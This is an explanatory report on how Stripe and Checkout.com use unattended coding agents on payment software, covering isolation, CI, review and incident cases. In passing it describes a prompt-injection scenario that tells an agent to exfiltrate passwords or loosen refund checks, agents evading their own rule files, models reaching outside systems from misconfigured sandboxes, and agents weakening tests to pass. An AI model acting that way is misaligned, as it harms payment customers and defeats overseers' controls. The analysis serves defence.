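# Coding agents in payment systems: safeguards and reliability risks of AI-written production code

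## How payment software works and how an agent's code reaches it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges a task done. Payment companies now use coding agents to change the software that approves card purchases and pays merchants. Some of these agents are unattended, which means that they go from an instruction to a finished proposal with no person steering them. By the count in Stripe's *Minions*, an article on the US payment company's in-house agents, its engineers accept more than a thousand such proposals a week. (Agents that shop or pay on a customer's behalf are a different technology and raise different problems.)

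Agent-written payment code can fail in the same ways as code written by people, who have made these mistakes for decades. The main difference is that agents produce more code, so it matters more that each proposed change is checked before it handles real money.

### One $80 card payment

Suppose a customer buys an $80 pair of shoes online with a debit card. The customer's bank, called the issuer, supplied the card. The shop has a contract with another bank, called the acquirer, which collects card payments for it. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, describes this arrangement for its examiners in *Merchant Processing* (2014). Payment companies such as Stripe and the Dutch firm Adyen handle the shop's side, and Adyen also acts as an acquirer.

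The payment begins with authorisation. The shop's website sends the card details and the amount through the payment company and the network to the issuer, which checks the account, approves the purchase and reserves $80. The issuer still holds the $80, but the customer can no longer spend it. A card reservation usually lasts 28 days, according to Adyen's *Payments lifecycle*, and the shop can still cancel until it collects the money.

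Capture is the instruction to collect the money. Adyen's system sends it automatically unless the shop chooses otherwise. The $80 is still at the issuer at that point, but the shop can no longer cancel the payment. Adyen tells merchants that they have to issue a refund to undo the sale. A refund is a separate transfer back to the customer, and it can take up to 40 days to reach their account.

In settlement, the issuer pays the network's settlement bank, which pays the acquirer. In the United States these transfers go over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Each transfer covers the net amount of many purchases, so the $80 is not sent separately. The acquirer holds the money until it pays the shop. Adyen's "Settled" status, for example, means only that Adyen has the funds. The final step is the payout, in which the acquirer sends the shop its money minus fees. American acquirers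 usually do this through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves money between bank accounts in large batches. Some acquirers pay the shop before they receive the issuer's money, and the OCC warns that this increases their exposure.

### The ledger and reconciliation

For some days, then, a payment company may hold money that belongs to somebody else, pooled with everybody else's. It keeps track of what it owes in a ledger. Square's *Books, an immutable double-entry accounting database service* (2019) describes how one payment company, now part of Block, built its own. Square uses double-entry bookkeeping, in which every event produces at least two lines that add up to zero. The $80 purchase looks like this:

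| Account | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payments | +$80 (debit) |
| Pending balance | −$80 (credit) |

In Square's notation, a negative balance is money Square owes, in this case to the shop. When Square pays the shop, it adds another pair of lines, +$80 on the pending balance and −$80 on payouts, and the pending balance returns to zero.

A ledger invariant is a rule the accounts must always satisfy. The simplest is that debits equal credits, which ordinary code can check on every entry. Suppose a programmer changes the fee calculation so that the ledger credits the shop with $77.60 but leaves out the line for the $2.40 fee. Debits then exceed credits by $2.40, and the database can reject the entry immediately.

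Stripe's engineers rely on a second invariant, described in Stripe's *Ledger*, that accounts which hold money only temporarily should end up empty. When a customer pays, the system puts the amount in one of these clearing accounts, and a later event releases it to the merchant's balance. If the release never happens or has the wrong merchant's identifier, the clearing account keeps a balance. A simple query for clearing accounts with nonzero balances will find that one payment among billions.

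Both invariants test only whether the ledger's entries agree with one another, so the entries can satisfy them and still be wrong. If a bug records the $80 purchase as $8 on both lines, the ledger still balances. Catching the error requires reconciliation, in which a company compares its own records with those of banks and card networks. The bank's report shows $80 where the ledger shows $8, and somebody investigates the difference.

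Reconciliation is slower than checking an invariant because it depends on data from other institutions. Stripe says this data can arrive malformed or with errors already in it. The company fully verifies 99.99% of its dollar volume within four days, which is impressive for a business that records five billion ledger events a day, but four days is a long time for a bad change to be live. The remaining 0.01% would be nearly $1.9 million of the $18.6 billion Stripe processed over one Black Friday weekend.

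### Charging the customer once

Payment software communicates over networks that can fail. Brandur Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for Stripe, separates three kinds of failure: the request fails before it reaches the server, it fails partway through the work, or the server finishes the work but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The client, the program that sent the request, often cannot tell which of these happened.

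In the third case, the shop's software asks the payment company to charge $80 for the shoes. The charge goes through, but the reply never arrives. After 30 seconds, the shop's software stops waiting and sends the request again. The payment company's server treats this as a new request and charges the card a second time, so the customer has paid $160 for one pair of shoes.

The remedy is idempotency, the property that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Before its first attempt, the client generates a unique string, called an idempotency key, and sends it with that request and every retry. The server stores the key with the result of the charge. When a retry arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result without charging the card again, so the total is $80. If the client generates a new key for the retry, the server can't match it to the first request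 and charges the card a second time, so the total is again $160.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes two limits on idempotency keys, at least in version 1 of the company's programming interface. If a program reuses a key with a different amount, the server returns an error. Stripe may also discard a key once it is 24 hours old, and the server then treats a request with that key as new. A program that retried Monday's unanswered payments on Wednesday could therefore charge people twice, even though it reused the original keys.

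A double charge is also hard to find afterwards. Each of the two $80 charges creates a balanced pair of ledger lines, so the ledger still balances. Reconciliation doesn't reveal the error either, because the bank moved $160 and its records match the payment company's. The charges don't match the shop's order list, which shows one pair of shoes, but the payment company may not be able to see that list, so the customer is often the first to notice.

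### From a task to production

Suppose an engineer at a payment company asks an agent to change an internal service that submits charges so that it retries three times after a timeout instead of once. The existing code creates one idempotency key and uses it for both attempts. The agent writes a loop but mistakenly creates the key inside it, so every attempt carries a different key. This example is invented, but the mistake is easy to make, and following it along the usual route to production shows what each check can and cannot catch.

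A coding agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's coding tool, Codex. A program sends the engineer's instructions to a language model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to edit a file or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop can repeat many times and stops when the model produces a closing message for the user. OpenAI describes the work at that point as complete from the agent's perspective, which doesn't mean the code is correct.

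A careful company runs this loop on an isolated development machine, a disposable computer for writing and testing code. The machine cannot reach real customer data or production, the live systems that handle real customers and money. If the agent runs a destructive command there, it can damage only that machine. Engineers call the extent of the damage that one bad change or machine could cause its blast radius. Isolation keeps the blast radius small while the agent is working, but it does not protect against mistakes in the finished code.

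Some companies also build fixed steps into the agent's run, such as running a linter, a program that scans code for known kinds of error. A linter is a deterministic check, meaning that it gives the same result each time, and it doesn't use a language model. The misplaced line is valid code in a sensible style, so an ordinary linter won't flag it.

The agent's proposal then becomes a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for checks and approval. Around this point, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the change, though the order varies by company. At Stripe, the tests run before the engineer opens the pull request. Most tests of a charging service use a stand-in for the bank, and the faulty loop passes if the stand-in answers every request or refuses every connection. CI catches the fault only if someone has thought to include a test in which the stand-in completes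 the charge, drops the reply and then counts how many charges it has made.

The pull request then goes to review. Many companies require two-person review, which means nobody can put a change into production without someone else's approval. The reviewer here sees perhaps a dozen changed lines. An engineer who knows about idempotency keys and reads slowly will spot the problem, but one with thirty other pull requests waiting might miss it. If the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code.

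In a staged rollout, the company releases merged code to a small share of traffic first and widens the release only if measurements stay normal. This works very well for faults that affect measurements such as error rates and response times. The faulty loop changes neither, because a retry with a fresh key succeeds just as a proper one would. The number of successful charges even rises slightly. The early stages of the rollout limit how many customers pay twice, but the company will detect the fault and stop the release only if it measures charges per order.

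When complaints arrive, an engineer can revert the change (undo the merge) and release the old code again, which may take minutes.

Happy Bhati's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues from this sort of sequence that companies should count a generated change as output only after it has passed its review, test, security, deployment and operational gates. This is a proposed way of counting, not an experimental result. The paper's point about benchmarks is hard to dispute, though. A coding benchmark usually starts from a well-formed task and ends when a set of hidden tests passes, so even a high score covers only the middle of the sequence.

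### Why a payment error is worse than a crashed page

Payment errors can be harder to detect, contain and undo than a web page crash, which is noticed within minutes, mostly affects only the site, and usually ends with a revert. They also bring legal duties. A case from 2021 shows all of this.

ACI Worldwide is a US company that processes bill payments, and one of its large customers was the mortgage servicer Mr. Cooper. On Friday 23 April 2021, ACI's contractors ran a performance test on its payment platform. They used real borrowers' data, although ACI's policy called for dummy records, and ACI had not properly separated the test system from production. The platform processed the test files as genuine and sent out 1.4 million instructions, worth $2.3 billion, to debit or credit the accounts of 478,568 borrowers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, reported these findings in *In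 the Matter of ACI Worldwide Corp. and ACI Payments, Inc* (2023).

ACI did not learn of the error until Saturday, when Mr. Cooper passed on a growing number of complaints from borrowers. By then ACI's bank, which had no reason to think the files unusual, had sent them into the ACH network. At one receiving bank, more than 60,000 accounts had over $330 million in combined debits by that morning, according to the CFPB's announcement.

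Stopping the test could not recall the instructions. ACI had to send a second set of files with opposite entries, which entered the network on Sunday, and both sets settled on Monday. For most borrowers, the correction arrived before any money left. But some banks had already reduced their customers' balances, and people could not make purchases or had to pay overdraft fees. The CFPB concluded that ACI had broken the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, among other laws, and ACI paid a $25 million penalty. A test caused all this, without any new release. Because coding agents run tests constantly, this is a strong argument for keeping the machines they use away from real data and live connections.

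Errors can also spread when other institutions try to protect themselves. In August 2025 German banks flagged millions of suspicious direct debits from PayPal and blocked its payments, including those for ordinary sales. The blocked payments totaled more than €10 billion, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report that did not name its sources and was relayed in English by Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. PayPal acknowledged a "temporary service interruption". TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* traced the problem to a failure in PayPal's fraud system and reported that merchants had to wait for their money.

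Reverting faulty code does not repair the records it created. Square's engineers designed their ledger so that nobody can edit or delete an entry, even one that a bug created. They add a new entry to correct the old one, and both stay visible. Stripe follows the same principle and puts large corrections through a two-phase review, with a report on how each would change the data. After reverting the retry loop, someone must therefore identify every customer who paid twice and write refund software, which also moves money.

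A bug that bills customers twice can produce claims for months, even if it was live for only an hour. The OCC lists duplicate billing as a standard ground for a chargeback, in which the issuer takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. Under the US rules as the OCC described them in 2014, credit card customers have 60 days from receiving a statement to report a dispute, and debit card customers generally get their money back within 10 business days of reporting an error. If a merchant cannot cover its chargebacks, the acquirer has to, and that liability can last for up to 180 days.

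### Knight Capital, August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, is one of the best-documented cases of a faulty deployment in a system that moves money, although it did not involve AI. It is well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission published detailed findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and they did not retest it. In July 2012 they wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would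 open on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, and the programmers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

Knight released the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The gradual release gave little protection because the programme that would use the flag had not yet opened.

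Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and in about 45 minutes turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell, and lost more than $460 million.

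Meanwhile, Knight's staff tried to revert by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This usual emergency measure made things worse because the old code still contained Power Peg, which incoming orders with the flag now triggered on those servers too.

The SEC found that the router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a control is much like a ledger invariant, and it would not have required anyone to remember what Power Peg was. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when volumes were high. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty along with its order, which lists a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the deployment among the measures that could have prevented the loss.

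## Stripe: agents that write code alone on isolated machines

Stripe calls its unattended coding agents minions. An engineer describes a task, usually in the chat program Slack, and a minion works on it alone until it has a change ready for review. Stripe reported merging over a thousand minion-written pull requests a week in a February 2026 article, and over 1,300 a week in a second article ten days later. People review all of these changes but write none of the code.

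Stripe built its own agent because its code is unusual. The codebase has hundreds of millions of lines, its backend is mostly written in Ruby, and it depends on in-house libraries that language models weren't trained on. The program that runs the minions' loop began as a copy of goose, an open-source coding agent from the payment company Block, which Stripe started adapting in late 2024. It uses Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI, according to Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents.

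Much of the minions' work consists of small tasks. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) reports that they do best on well-defined tasks such as changing configuration, updating third-party libraries and making minor cleanups to existing code. Stripe's public demonstrations have also involved small tasks. In its *Developer keynote* from April 2026, an executive had a minion remove an outdated "public preview" badge from a documentation page.

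### One run, from Slack to review

Suppose an engineer gives a minion the retry change, so that an internal service will try a timed-out charge three times instead of once. The engineer starts the run from the Slack thread where they discussed the change with a colleague. Steve Kaliski, an engineer at the company, demonstrates this to podcast host Claire Vo (2026) in *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji*, where he starts a run just by adding an emoji reaction to a message. The emoji determines which code repository the minion will work in. The model receives the instruction "Implement this task completely," followed by the message.

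Before the model runs, ordinary code fetches the contents of promising links in the request, such as a ticket or internal documentation. The minion therefore starts with the material the engineer was looking at, even if the model would not have looked it up.

The system also gives the run its own isolated development machine, which Stripe calls a devbox, a rented Amazon server with Stripe's source code and services already loaded. Stripe keeps a pool ready, so getting a new one takes about ten seconds. Human engineers write most of their code on the same kind of machine, and one engineer may have half a dozen running at a time, each for a different task.

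The run then follows a blueprint, a workflow written in ordinary code. Some steps are fixed, and the agent controls others. In a step labelled "Implement task", the model chooses which files to read and edit and which commands to run. When it has finished, the blueprint runs a set of linters without input from the model, and repeats them until the obvious problems are gone. Another fixed step pushes the code, uploading it to Stripe's shared system. At that point, a local check picks the lint rules relevant to the change and runs them in under five seconds.

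CI now builds and tests the change. Some of Stripe's tests come with automatic repairs for common failures, which the system applies. If a failed test has no such repair, the blueprint sends the failure back to the agent, which gets one chance to fix it. The system then pushes the code again, CI runs a second time, and the minion's work ends whether or not the tests pass.

The engineer can read the minion's decisions and actions on a web page. If the code looks right, the engineer opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it; the minion cannot merge its own work. If the code doesn't look right, the engineer can send the minion new instructions or finish the job by hand. Stripe says that even a flawed run is often a good starting point.

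### Isolation in place of permission prompts

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop usually asks for approval before it runs a risky command, because it may be able to use the engineer's own passwords and access rights. This safeguard only works if someone is there to read the request and understands the command. Minions run unattended, and Kaliski starts some of them by phone on the way to work.

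Stripe therefore removed the prompts, so a minion can run any command on its devbox without asking. Stripe can allow this because the devbox sits in a test environment, with no access to production services or real user data and no open connection to the internet. If a minion wrongly deletes every row of a database, only test data is lost. The damage is limited to one devbox, which the engineer can replace in ten seconds.

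This is a better safeguard than prompting for an unattended agent, and I would expect it to be better for many attended ones too.

 

The devbox's limits apply to every command, including ones nobody anticipated, and they don't depend on the model following instructions or on a person judging each command correctly. Ona's *What we learned at the Background Agents summit* relays a similar argument from two security engineers, who said that agents reason their way around rules written at their own level. Ona sells isolated environments for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the mechanism is simple. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that lists its forbidden commands, but it cannot edit a network rule that another machine enforces.

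Stripe built devboxes for people long before it had coding agents. Alistair Gray, the engineer who wrote both February articles, told the summit that the devboxes were a "strategy credit", an old investment that proved useful in a new way. Companies without devboxes have more to do. Stripe found it hard to restrict an agent properly on a laptop while giving it all the power of a developer's command line.

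This setup relies heavily on one boundary, and if somebody misconfigures it, no person is there to refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach and break into real outside systems. ACI's $2.3 billion mistake also began with a test system that the company had not properly separated from production. A payment company that gives up permission prompts should keep testing the boundary, for example with a program that regularly tries to reach production from a devbox and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

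### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Isolation also limits the damage from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system will read. A language model receives its task and its reading material as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell an engineer's request from a sentence in a document. Minions read Slack threads, linked pages, tickets, source code and build results. Suppose a merchant sends Stripe a complaint with a line telling any AI system that reads it to collect the passwords on its machine and send them to a web address, and an employee pastes the complaint into a ticket.

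If an agent on an engineer's laptop obeys an attacker's instructions, the attacker may get working passwords. A minion has no real customer records to collect, and the devbox's network limits should block any connection to the attacker's address. The attack should therefore fail even if it fools the model, which matters because nobody has a dependable way to make a model immune to such tricks.

The attacker could still use a hidden instruction to make a minion write a small, harmful change to payment software, such as loosening the check on who may request a refund. The network limits don't prevent this, because the change leaves the devbox as a pull request, just as legitimate changes do. Tests and reviewers have to catch it, and a reviewer who expects honest mistakes may not be looking for sabotage.

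Code can also do harm before anyone reviews it, because CI must run it to test it. Stripe's *Fast builds, secure builds. Choose two* describes how the company protects this stage. To save time, the build system keeps finished pieces of software in a shared store and reuses them. If any build could write to that store, an attacker could replace the program that handles customers' invoices with one that sends the money to a personal bank account. The attacker would not need approval to change that program.

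Stripe lets only trusted machines write to the store. Those machines also have to run untrusted code, so they run each build step in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the step from the store and from other people's builds. The same protection applies to code from an agent that has followed a hidden instruction, although the article discusses attackers in general and doesn't mention minions.

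### Tools that reach beyond the machine

Minions need some access beyond their isolated machines to read tickets or find out why a build failed. Stripe provides this access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call other programs. A central server called Toolshed offers nearly 500 tools, each a deliberate exception to the isolation, which connect to Stripe's internal systems and to outside services the company uses.

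Minions get a small selection of these tools by default, and engineers can add more groups of tools for their own minions. Stripe says it keeps the selection small because agents work better with fewer tools to choose from. This also improves security, because a hidden instruction can only misuse tools that the minion has. Adding more tools weakens that protection.

A separate security system prevents minions from using their tools for destructive actions. Stripe does not explain which actions count as destructive, and the definition matters. Many companies control live software with feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release. A tool that could change a production flag would let an agent alter live payments without a pull request, and Knight Capital's losses began with a flag that set off the wrong code. A tool that posts comments on tickets destroys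 nothing, but an agent could use it to put confidential information where an attacker can read it. A stricter rule, under which the tools may read but a minion may write only to its own proposed change, would be easier to defend.

Stripe has automated some work on its production systems, but with a very different kind of software. *How Stripe uses graph search and state machines* (Mehta and Samant, 2026) describes a system that repairs the company's live databases, which handled $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025. Each database keeps several copies of its data on different machines, and some copies vote on which one is in charge. When something breaks, the system simulates possible sequences of repairs and looks for the shortest one that restores the database. It rejects any sequence that would pass through an unsafe state, such as one in which most of the voting copies are down.

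The repair system chooses its actions with a search algorithm, and its safety rules are checks in code. It has cut alerts to engineers by 30%. A minion, by contrast, can only propose a change to production. This division seems sensible for a payment company, although Stripe has not presented it as a general policy.

### Fixed steps and local rules

To get the finished code right, Stripe relies on other measures, starting with the blueprint.

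A model told to run the linters usually does, but it may skip them, for example when a change is small. A fixed step runs them every time. Stripe says that handling small, predictable decisions in code also saves money and gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. A blueprint can also limit the tools and background material in each of the agent's steps to what that step needs. Some teams have written blueprints for migrations, which require similar changes across the codebase that vary too much for a simple script.

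A blueprint guarantees that a check will run, but the check may still miss a bug. The linters, for example, would not catch the misplaced idempotency key.

Rule files, which are written instructions for agents about how to work in a codebase, such as which library to use, have a better chance of preventing that mistake. Stripe has so many rules that loading them all would fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, before the agent started work. Stripe therefore attaches most rules to particular directories or file types, and a minion receives them when it reaches that part of the code. For example, a minion that reaches the directory for charging cards could receive a rule to create the idempotency key once, before the first attempt.

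Still, somebody has to write the rule, and the model can fail to follow it. When breaking a rule could cost customers money, a company should also enforce it with a test or a custom linter. Stripe's engineers also use Cursor and Claude Code, which read the same rule files, so correcting a rule for one agent corrects it for all three. This makes the rules more likely to stay up to date.

### Three million tests, of which few run

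Stripe has more than three million tests, according to both February articles. When a minion changes code, CI runs only the tests that seem relevant. An April 2026 article from Stripe gives figures for the company's main Ruby codebase, which has about 100,000 test files containing some 1.2 million individual tests. The article doesn't explain how this count relates to the three million. Running all 1.2 million tests one after another would take four months. An average build runs about 5% of the suite, and at least half of all builds run less than 0.5%, or a few hundred test files.

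To select tests, CI uses a small program that records every file a test opens while it runs. When somebody later changes a file, CI runs the tests that opened it last time. The records cover configuration files and templates as well as code, which is useful because a payment bug can easily come from a wrong setting. If the changed file is one that every test loads at the start, CI runs everything. It also repeats any test that failed before, and it always runs a small group of tests that search through directories, because a new file could affect them without appearing in the records.

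Any such system could skip a test that would have failed. Stripe's method looks sound on this point, since a Ruby program has to open a file to use it. Gaps in the tests themselves are a more serious problem. CI would select every test that loads the retry code, but the faulty loop would still pass if none of them simulated a lost reply. Minions also write tests, according to InfoQ, but a model that has misunderstood when to create the key may well write a test with the same misunderstanding.

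Stripe limits a minion to two CI rounds because each round costs money in computing time and model use, and Stripe believes that further rounds bring diminishing returns. Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a software vendor's review of the public record, suggests that the real reason is pressure on CI, which handles around 50,000 builds a week, a number that is rising. The minions' merged changes can account for only about 2,600 of those builds, even if every change used both rounds, so they are probably not the main source of the pressure. Unsuccessful runs would add to that figure, but Stripe has not said how many there are.

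The limit has another advantage, which Stripe doesn't mention. An agent with unlimited attempts may eventually make a test pass without fixing the fault, for example by weakening the test. After two rounds, an engineer gets the branch with any failures still showing and can work out what is wrong.

### After the merge

The devbox no longer protects customers once Stripe merges and releases a change. The retry code, which could reach only test data in the devbox, may now charge real cards. Customers then depend on what the tests and reviewers caught and on how Stripe releases its software.

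Vo lists two of Stripe's protections at this stage. Synthetic tests send artificial transactions through the whole system to see whether they work. Blue-green deployment keeps the old version of a program available beside the new one, so the company can quickly switch traffic back. Both are valuable, but neither helps much with the faulty retry. A synthetic payment that gets its reply on the first attempt never reaches the retry code, and switching back to the old version does not refund customers who have already paid twice.

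Human review is therefore very important. At Stripe, two engineers normally see each change, the one who started the minion and the one who reviews the pull request. But Kaliski told Vo that product managers, designers and customer-facing staff can also start minions. A product manager can tell whether a web page looks right but probably can't judge a change to retry logic, which leaves the reviewer as the only person qualified to check it. Stripe has not published figures on how often this happens.

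Kaliski also expects review to become a bottleneck as writing code gets easier. Gray discussed the same problem in a talk in May, and the summary in Background Agents' *Stripe Minions* (2026) mentions risk profiles and code ownership as part of how Stripe reviews agents' work. Because reviewers' attention is limited, it would be sensible to give riskier changes to the people who know that code best, though how much human reviewers catch is disputed.

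### What the published numbers leave out

Stripe's later figures for minions are too vague to show clearly whether the number of pull requests grew, or by how much. In April the company said minions shipped over 1,000 pull requests to production every week, which is no higher than the figure it reported in February. The summary of Gray's May talk refers to "thousands" a week.

Minions also write only a small part of Stripe's AI-assisted code. According to the April keynote, engineers using AI assistants created another 57,000 pull requests in March, 140% more than three months earlier. That is nearly 13,000 a week, or about ten times the minions' February figure, although the March figure covers all pull requests created and the February figure only those merged. By then, 91% of Stripe's engineers were using AI tools daily.

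Port found that Stripe had published only the volume of pull requests, the number of tools, the size of the test suite and the limit on CI rounds, none of which measures reliability. Stripe has not published how often it reverts minions' changes, how many incidents they cause, or what share of them touch code that moves money. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) describes the company's published tests of how well coding agents build payment integrations, but those tests concern software that Stripe's customers would run.

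The missing share is especially important. Stripe says its code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year, and InfoQ repeats this when describing the code that minions work on, but the figure applies to the codebase as a whole. Removing a badge from a documentation page and changing how the ledger records a fee each count as one pull request, and 1,300 changes of the first kind would provide almost no evidence about whether minions can safely make the second.

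Even a low failure rate would matter at this volume. If one merged change in a thousand caused a payment error, Stripe would have nearly 70 such errors a year. That rate is only an illustration, and the true one could be far lower. Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, has been more open than Stripe about its own experience. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code, and that incidents rose roughly in proportion.

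Honeycomb's result suggests that agents can increase the number of failures even if their code is no worse than people's, because more changes are made. Stripe may have avoided this because its testing is unusually good and it gives minions many small, routine jobs. Checking this would require Stripe's revert and incident rates for both minions' changes and human-written ones, with changes to payment-critical code counted separately.

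## Checkout.com: an agent limited to small, well-defined tasks

Stripe's main protection is the machine its agents run on, while Checkout.com, a payment company whose technology staff work mainly in London, relies more on keeping each task small. City AM's *Checkout.com defies AI job fears with hiring spree* reports that it processed $300 billion of payments in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Mariano Albera, CTO, Checkout.com* lists eBay, Vinted and Klarna among its customers. The company's in-house coding agent, Agent HAL, turns tickets (written requests for work) from a team's backlog into pull requests.

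Asher (2026) reported in *How Agent HAL has become a core part of how Checkout.com ships* that HAL was generating 18% of all pull requests opened across the company in June 2026. Five weeks later, Elgar (2026) wrote in *Operationalizing AI in engineering and beyond* that HAL's share of tickets in teams that had adopted it was 18% in June and averaged 8% over the first half of the year. It would be a coincidence if both June shares were 18%, so one of the posts may have misdescribed the figure.

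Most of Checkout.com's AI-assisted code comes from engineers using other tools. According to *How we’re using AI to accelerate our velocity and compound our learning* (Colbeci, 2026), about 10% of its pull requests had some AI involvement in September 2025 and 95% in March 2026. The company soon edited that post, which now puts the share at "the majority" by the end of May. Merged pull requests rose by 56% between October 2025 and April 2026, though some of that may reflect hiring, since the workforce grew by 15% during 2025. Like Stripe, Checkout.com has not published how often it reverts these changes or how many incidents they cause.

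### Checking the ticket first

HAL starts work only in response to a labelled ticket, a scheduled job or activity on a pull request it already owns. If something goes wrong, investigators can therefore trace the run to a specific instruction. An engineer who is watching can also stop a run in one step, but part of HAL's appeal is that it can work overnight, when engineers may not be watching.

The first control applies before HAL writes any code. HAL regularly scores how ready each new ticket is and writes the result on the ticket. If a ticket lacks detail, HAL asks for more and doesn't start. Asher does not describe the scale, but *Asking What Matters* (2026) illustrates what such a score can measure. Experts rated real software tasks from 0 to 3 by how much information was missing that an agent would need to write a correct fix without guessing. Of 112 tasks with serious gaps, 12% lacked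 the steps to reproduce the problem.

A ticket that reads clearly but omits a rule is harder to catch. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents worked out before writing code with a verified list of what they needed to know. The agents were best at identifying a task's purpose and scope, and weaker on the code's structure and the meaning of its data. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the expected points about where to make a change, but only 41.6% of those about constraints and how to verify the result.

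The ticket "Retry a timed-out charge up to three times" is clear and would probably score well, but it omits the requirement that every attempt carry the same idempotency key. For tickets that touch charges, refunds or the ledger, a payment company could add a standard question to the readiness check about which rule must still hold after the change and which test will show that it does.

### From finished code to approval

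Once HAL has written the code, a separate reviewing agent compares it with the ticket. This reviewer has its own standing instructions and starts with fresh context, so it has not seen the first agent's reasoning. Asher explains that an agent checking its own interpretation in the same context could be "confidently wrong twice over". If the code does not satisfy the ticket, HAL reports what is missing and stops without opening a pull request.

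Suppose a ticket asks for a second approval on refunds above $500, and HAL writes code that compares the amount with 500 without checking the currency. A refund of 600 yen, worth a few dollars, would then need two approvals. A reviewer that reads the ticket afresh has a good chance of noticing the dollar sign, but it is less likely to notice the misplaced idempotency key, because the ticket doesn't mention keys. It is also disputed how independently one AI model can review another's work.

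HAL's pull requests then go through the same tests and security scans as anyone else's. HAL repairs failing tests itself and keeps its branch up to date as other engineers change the shared code. Stripe stops its agents after two rounds of CI, but Asher mentions no such limit for HAL. Reviewers should therefore look closely at any test that HAL has edited. Approval should also lapse if HAL later changes the code.

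Finally, a named person must approve the change, and nothing merges automatically. A company has to set this rule explicitly in its software. Since September 2026, GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, has let customers count its AI reviewer's approval towards the number they require, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, but once it is on, the AI reviewer's approval alone can satisfy a rule that requires one approval. Checkout.com may relax its own rule. Asher says a human has the final word "for now", and Colbeci expects the guardrails to change as confidence grows.

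### Why the requester cannot approve

At Checkout.com, the people who described a change cannot approve it. This separation of duties ensures that at least two people are involved even when an agent writes the code. Without it, Maria could ask HAL for a change and then approve HAL's pull request herself. The record would show an author and a different approver, but only one person would have been involved.

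The rule helps with honest mistakes. Suppose Maria believes that a shop's 2% fee is based on sales after refunds, when the contract bases it on sales before refunds. With $1,000 of sales and $200 of refunds, the shop would pay $16 instead of $20. HAL builds what the ticket describes, the reviewing agent finds that the code matches the ticket, and Maria sees what she expected. Tom has a chance of catching the error because he didn't write the ticket.

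The rule also makes fraud harder. A dishonest employee could write a ticket asking for payouts that a shop's bank rejects to go to a "holding account", and give the number of an account he controls. HAL cannot check who owns it. If the employee could approve the pull request himself, he could act alone, but under Checkout.com's rule he has to deceive or recruit a colleague. GitHub enforces a similar rule for its coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number of approvals.

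Review comments can weaken this protection. HAL responds to activity on its own pull requests, so Tom might comment that the payouts should go to a different account, wait for HAL to make the change and then approve it. He would then have both requested and approved that part of the code. A human author could have objected to the comment. A strict rule would therefore treat anyone whose instructions shaped the code as a requester, including people who edited the ticket or set up the scheduled job. Card-industry rules on code review also call for a reviewer other than the author, but any human reviewer formally meets that condition when the author is a machine.

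### A security alert on a Friday afternoon

Asher's main example of maintenance work involves dependencies, the packages of outside code that a program uses. In one case, alerts warned that a Checkout.com service might contain known security flaws. Only some of the alerts were real, and sorting them would once have taken an engineer half a day. HAL read each advisory (the public notice describing a flaw), updated the affected packages, ran the tests, opened a pull request and cleared the alerts. The engineer only had to confirm that the change was limited to dependencies, glance at the tests and merge it. HAL does the same job on a schedule across many repositories.

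The speed is valuable because attackers can exploit a known flaw over a weekend. But a "dependencies only" change may affect more code than the reviewer sees. Changing a version number from 4.1 to 4.2 edits one line but may replace thousands of lines of running code.

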